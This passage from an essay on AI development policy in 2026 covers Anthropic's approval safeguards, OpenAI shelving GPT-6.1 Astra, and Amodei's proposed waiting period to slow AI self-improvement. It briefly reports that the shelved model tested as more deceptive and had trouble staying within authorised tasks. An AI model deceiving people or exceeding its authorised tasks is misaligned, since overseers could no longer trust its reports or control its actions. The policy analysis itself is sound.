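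Anthropic has added some protection against this. When a comparison with competitors plays a major part in its decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. These measures make it harder to use the argument carelessly, but they don't specify when Anthropic must not go ahead.

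Anthropic's plans for investors show how strong the pressure to continue is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version of the company's filing as making automated AI research the core of its business plan. Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this. A company that believes this would find it very hard to stop just when the automation starts to work.

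### Did anyone slow down in 2026?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to safety chief Saachi Jain. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes reports that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is evidence that a leading company will give up a planned launch for safety reasons, even when it has strong competitors.

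OpenAI's decision to shelve a release is weaker evidence that a company would pause inside the window. OpenAI kept building models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision also depended on how the shelved model behaved, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that passed every alignment test but was capable enough to be dangerous if the tests were wrong.

Others wanted rules that would apply to everyone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter urging the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call.

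In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

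The wait is short, but the limit it puts on the feedback loop would matter more as research speeds up. If every model had to wait 60 days before it could help build its successor, there could be at most about six rounds of self-improvement a year, even if AI could build a new model in a week. A 90-day wait would allow only four. During the wait, the company could use the new model for safety research, so safety research could have two or three months with better AI than capabilities research had.

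Companies could weaken the rule by continuing to build the next model with the help of the old one, so capabilities research would slow down but not stop. They could also release a series of small improvements and claim that no single model was "much stronger" than the last. Defining "much stronger" would raise the same problems of measurement and judgement as Anthropic's factor of two. A waiting period alone also would not require a company to give the extra time or computing power to its safety researchers.

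David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit. The objection has some merit, since large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up.

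Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic. He takes its filing to mean that it will accept evaluators inside the company even if no other developer does, but will adopt the rest of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry does. On that reading, the part that would slow research depends on a law that doesn't exist or on an agreement among competitors, which could raise antitrust problems. A national law also wouldn't cover developers in other countries, and American companies could cite them as another reason to continue.
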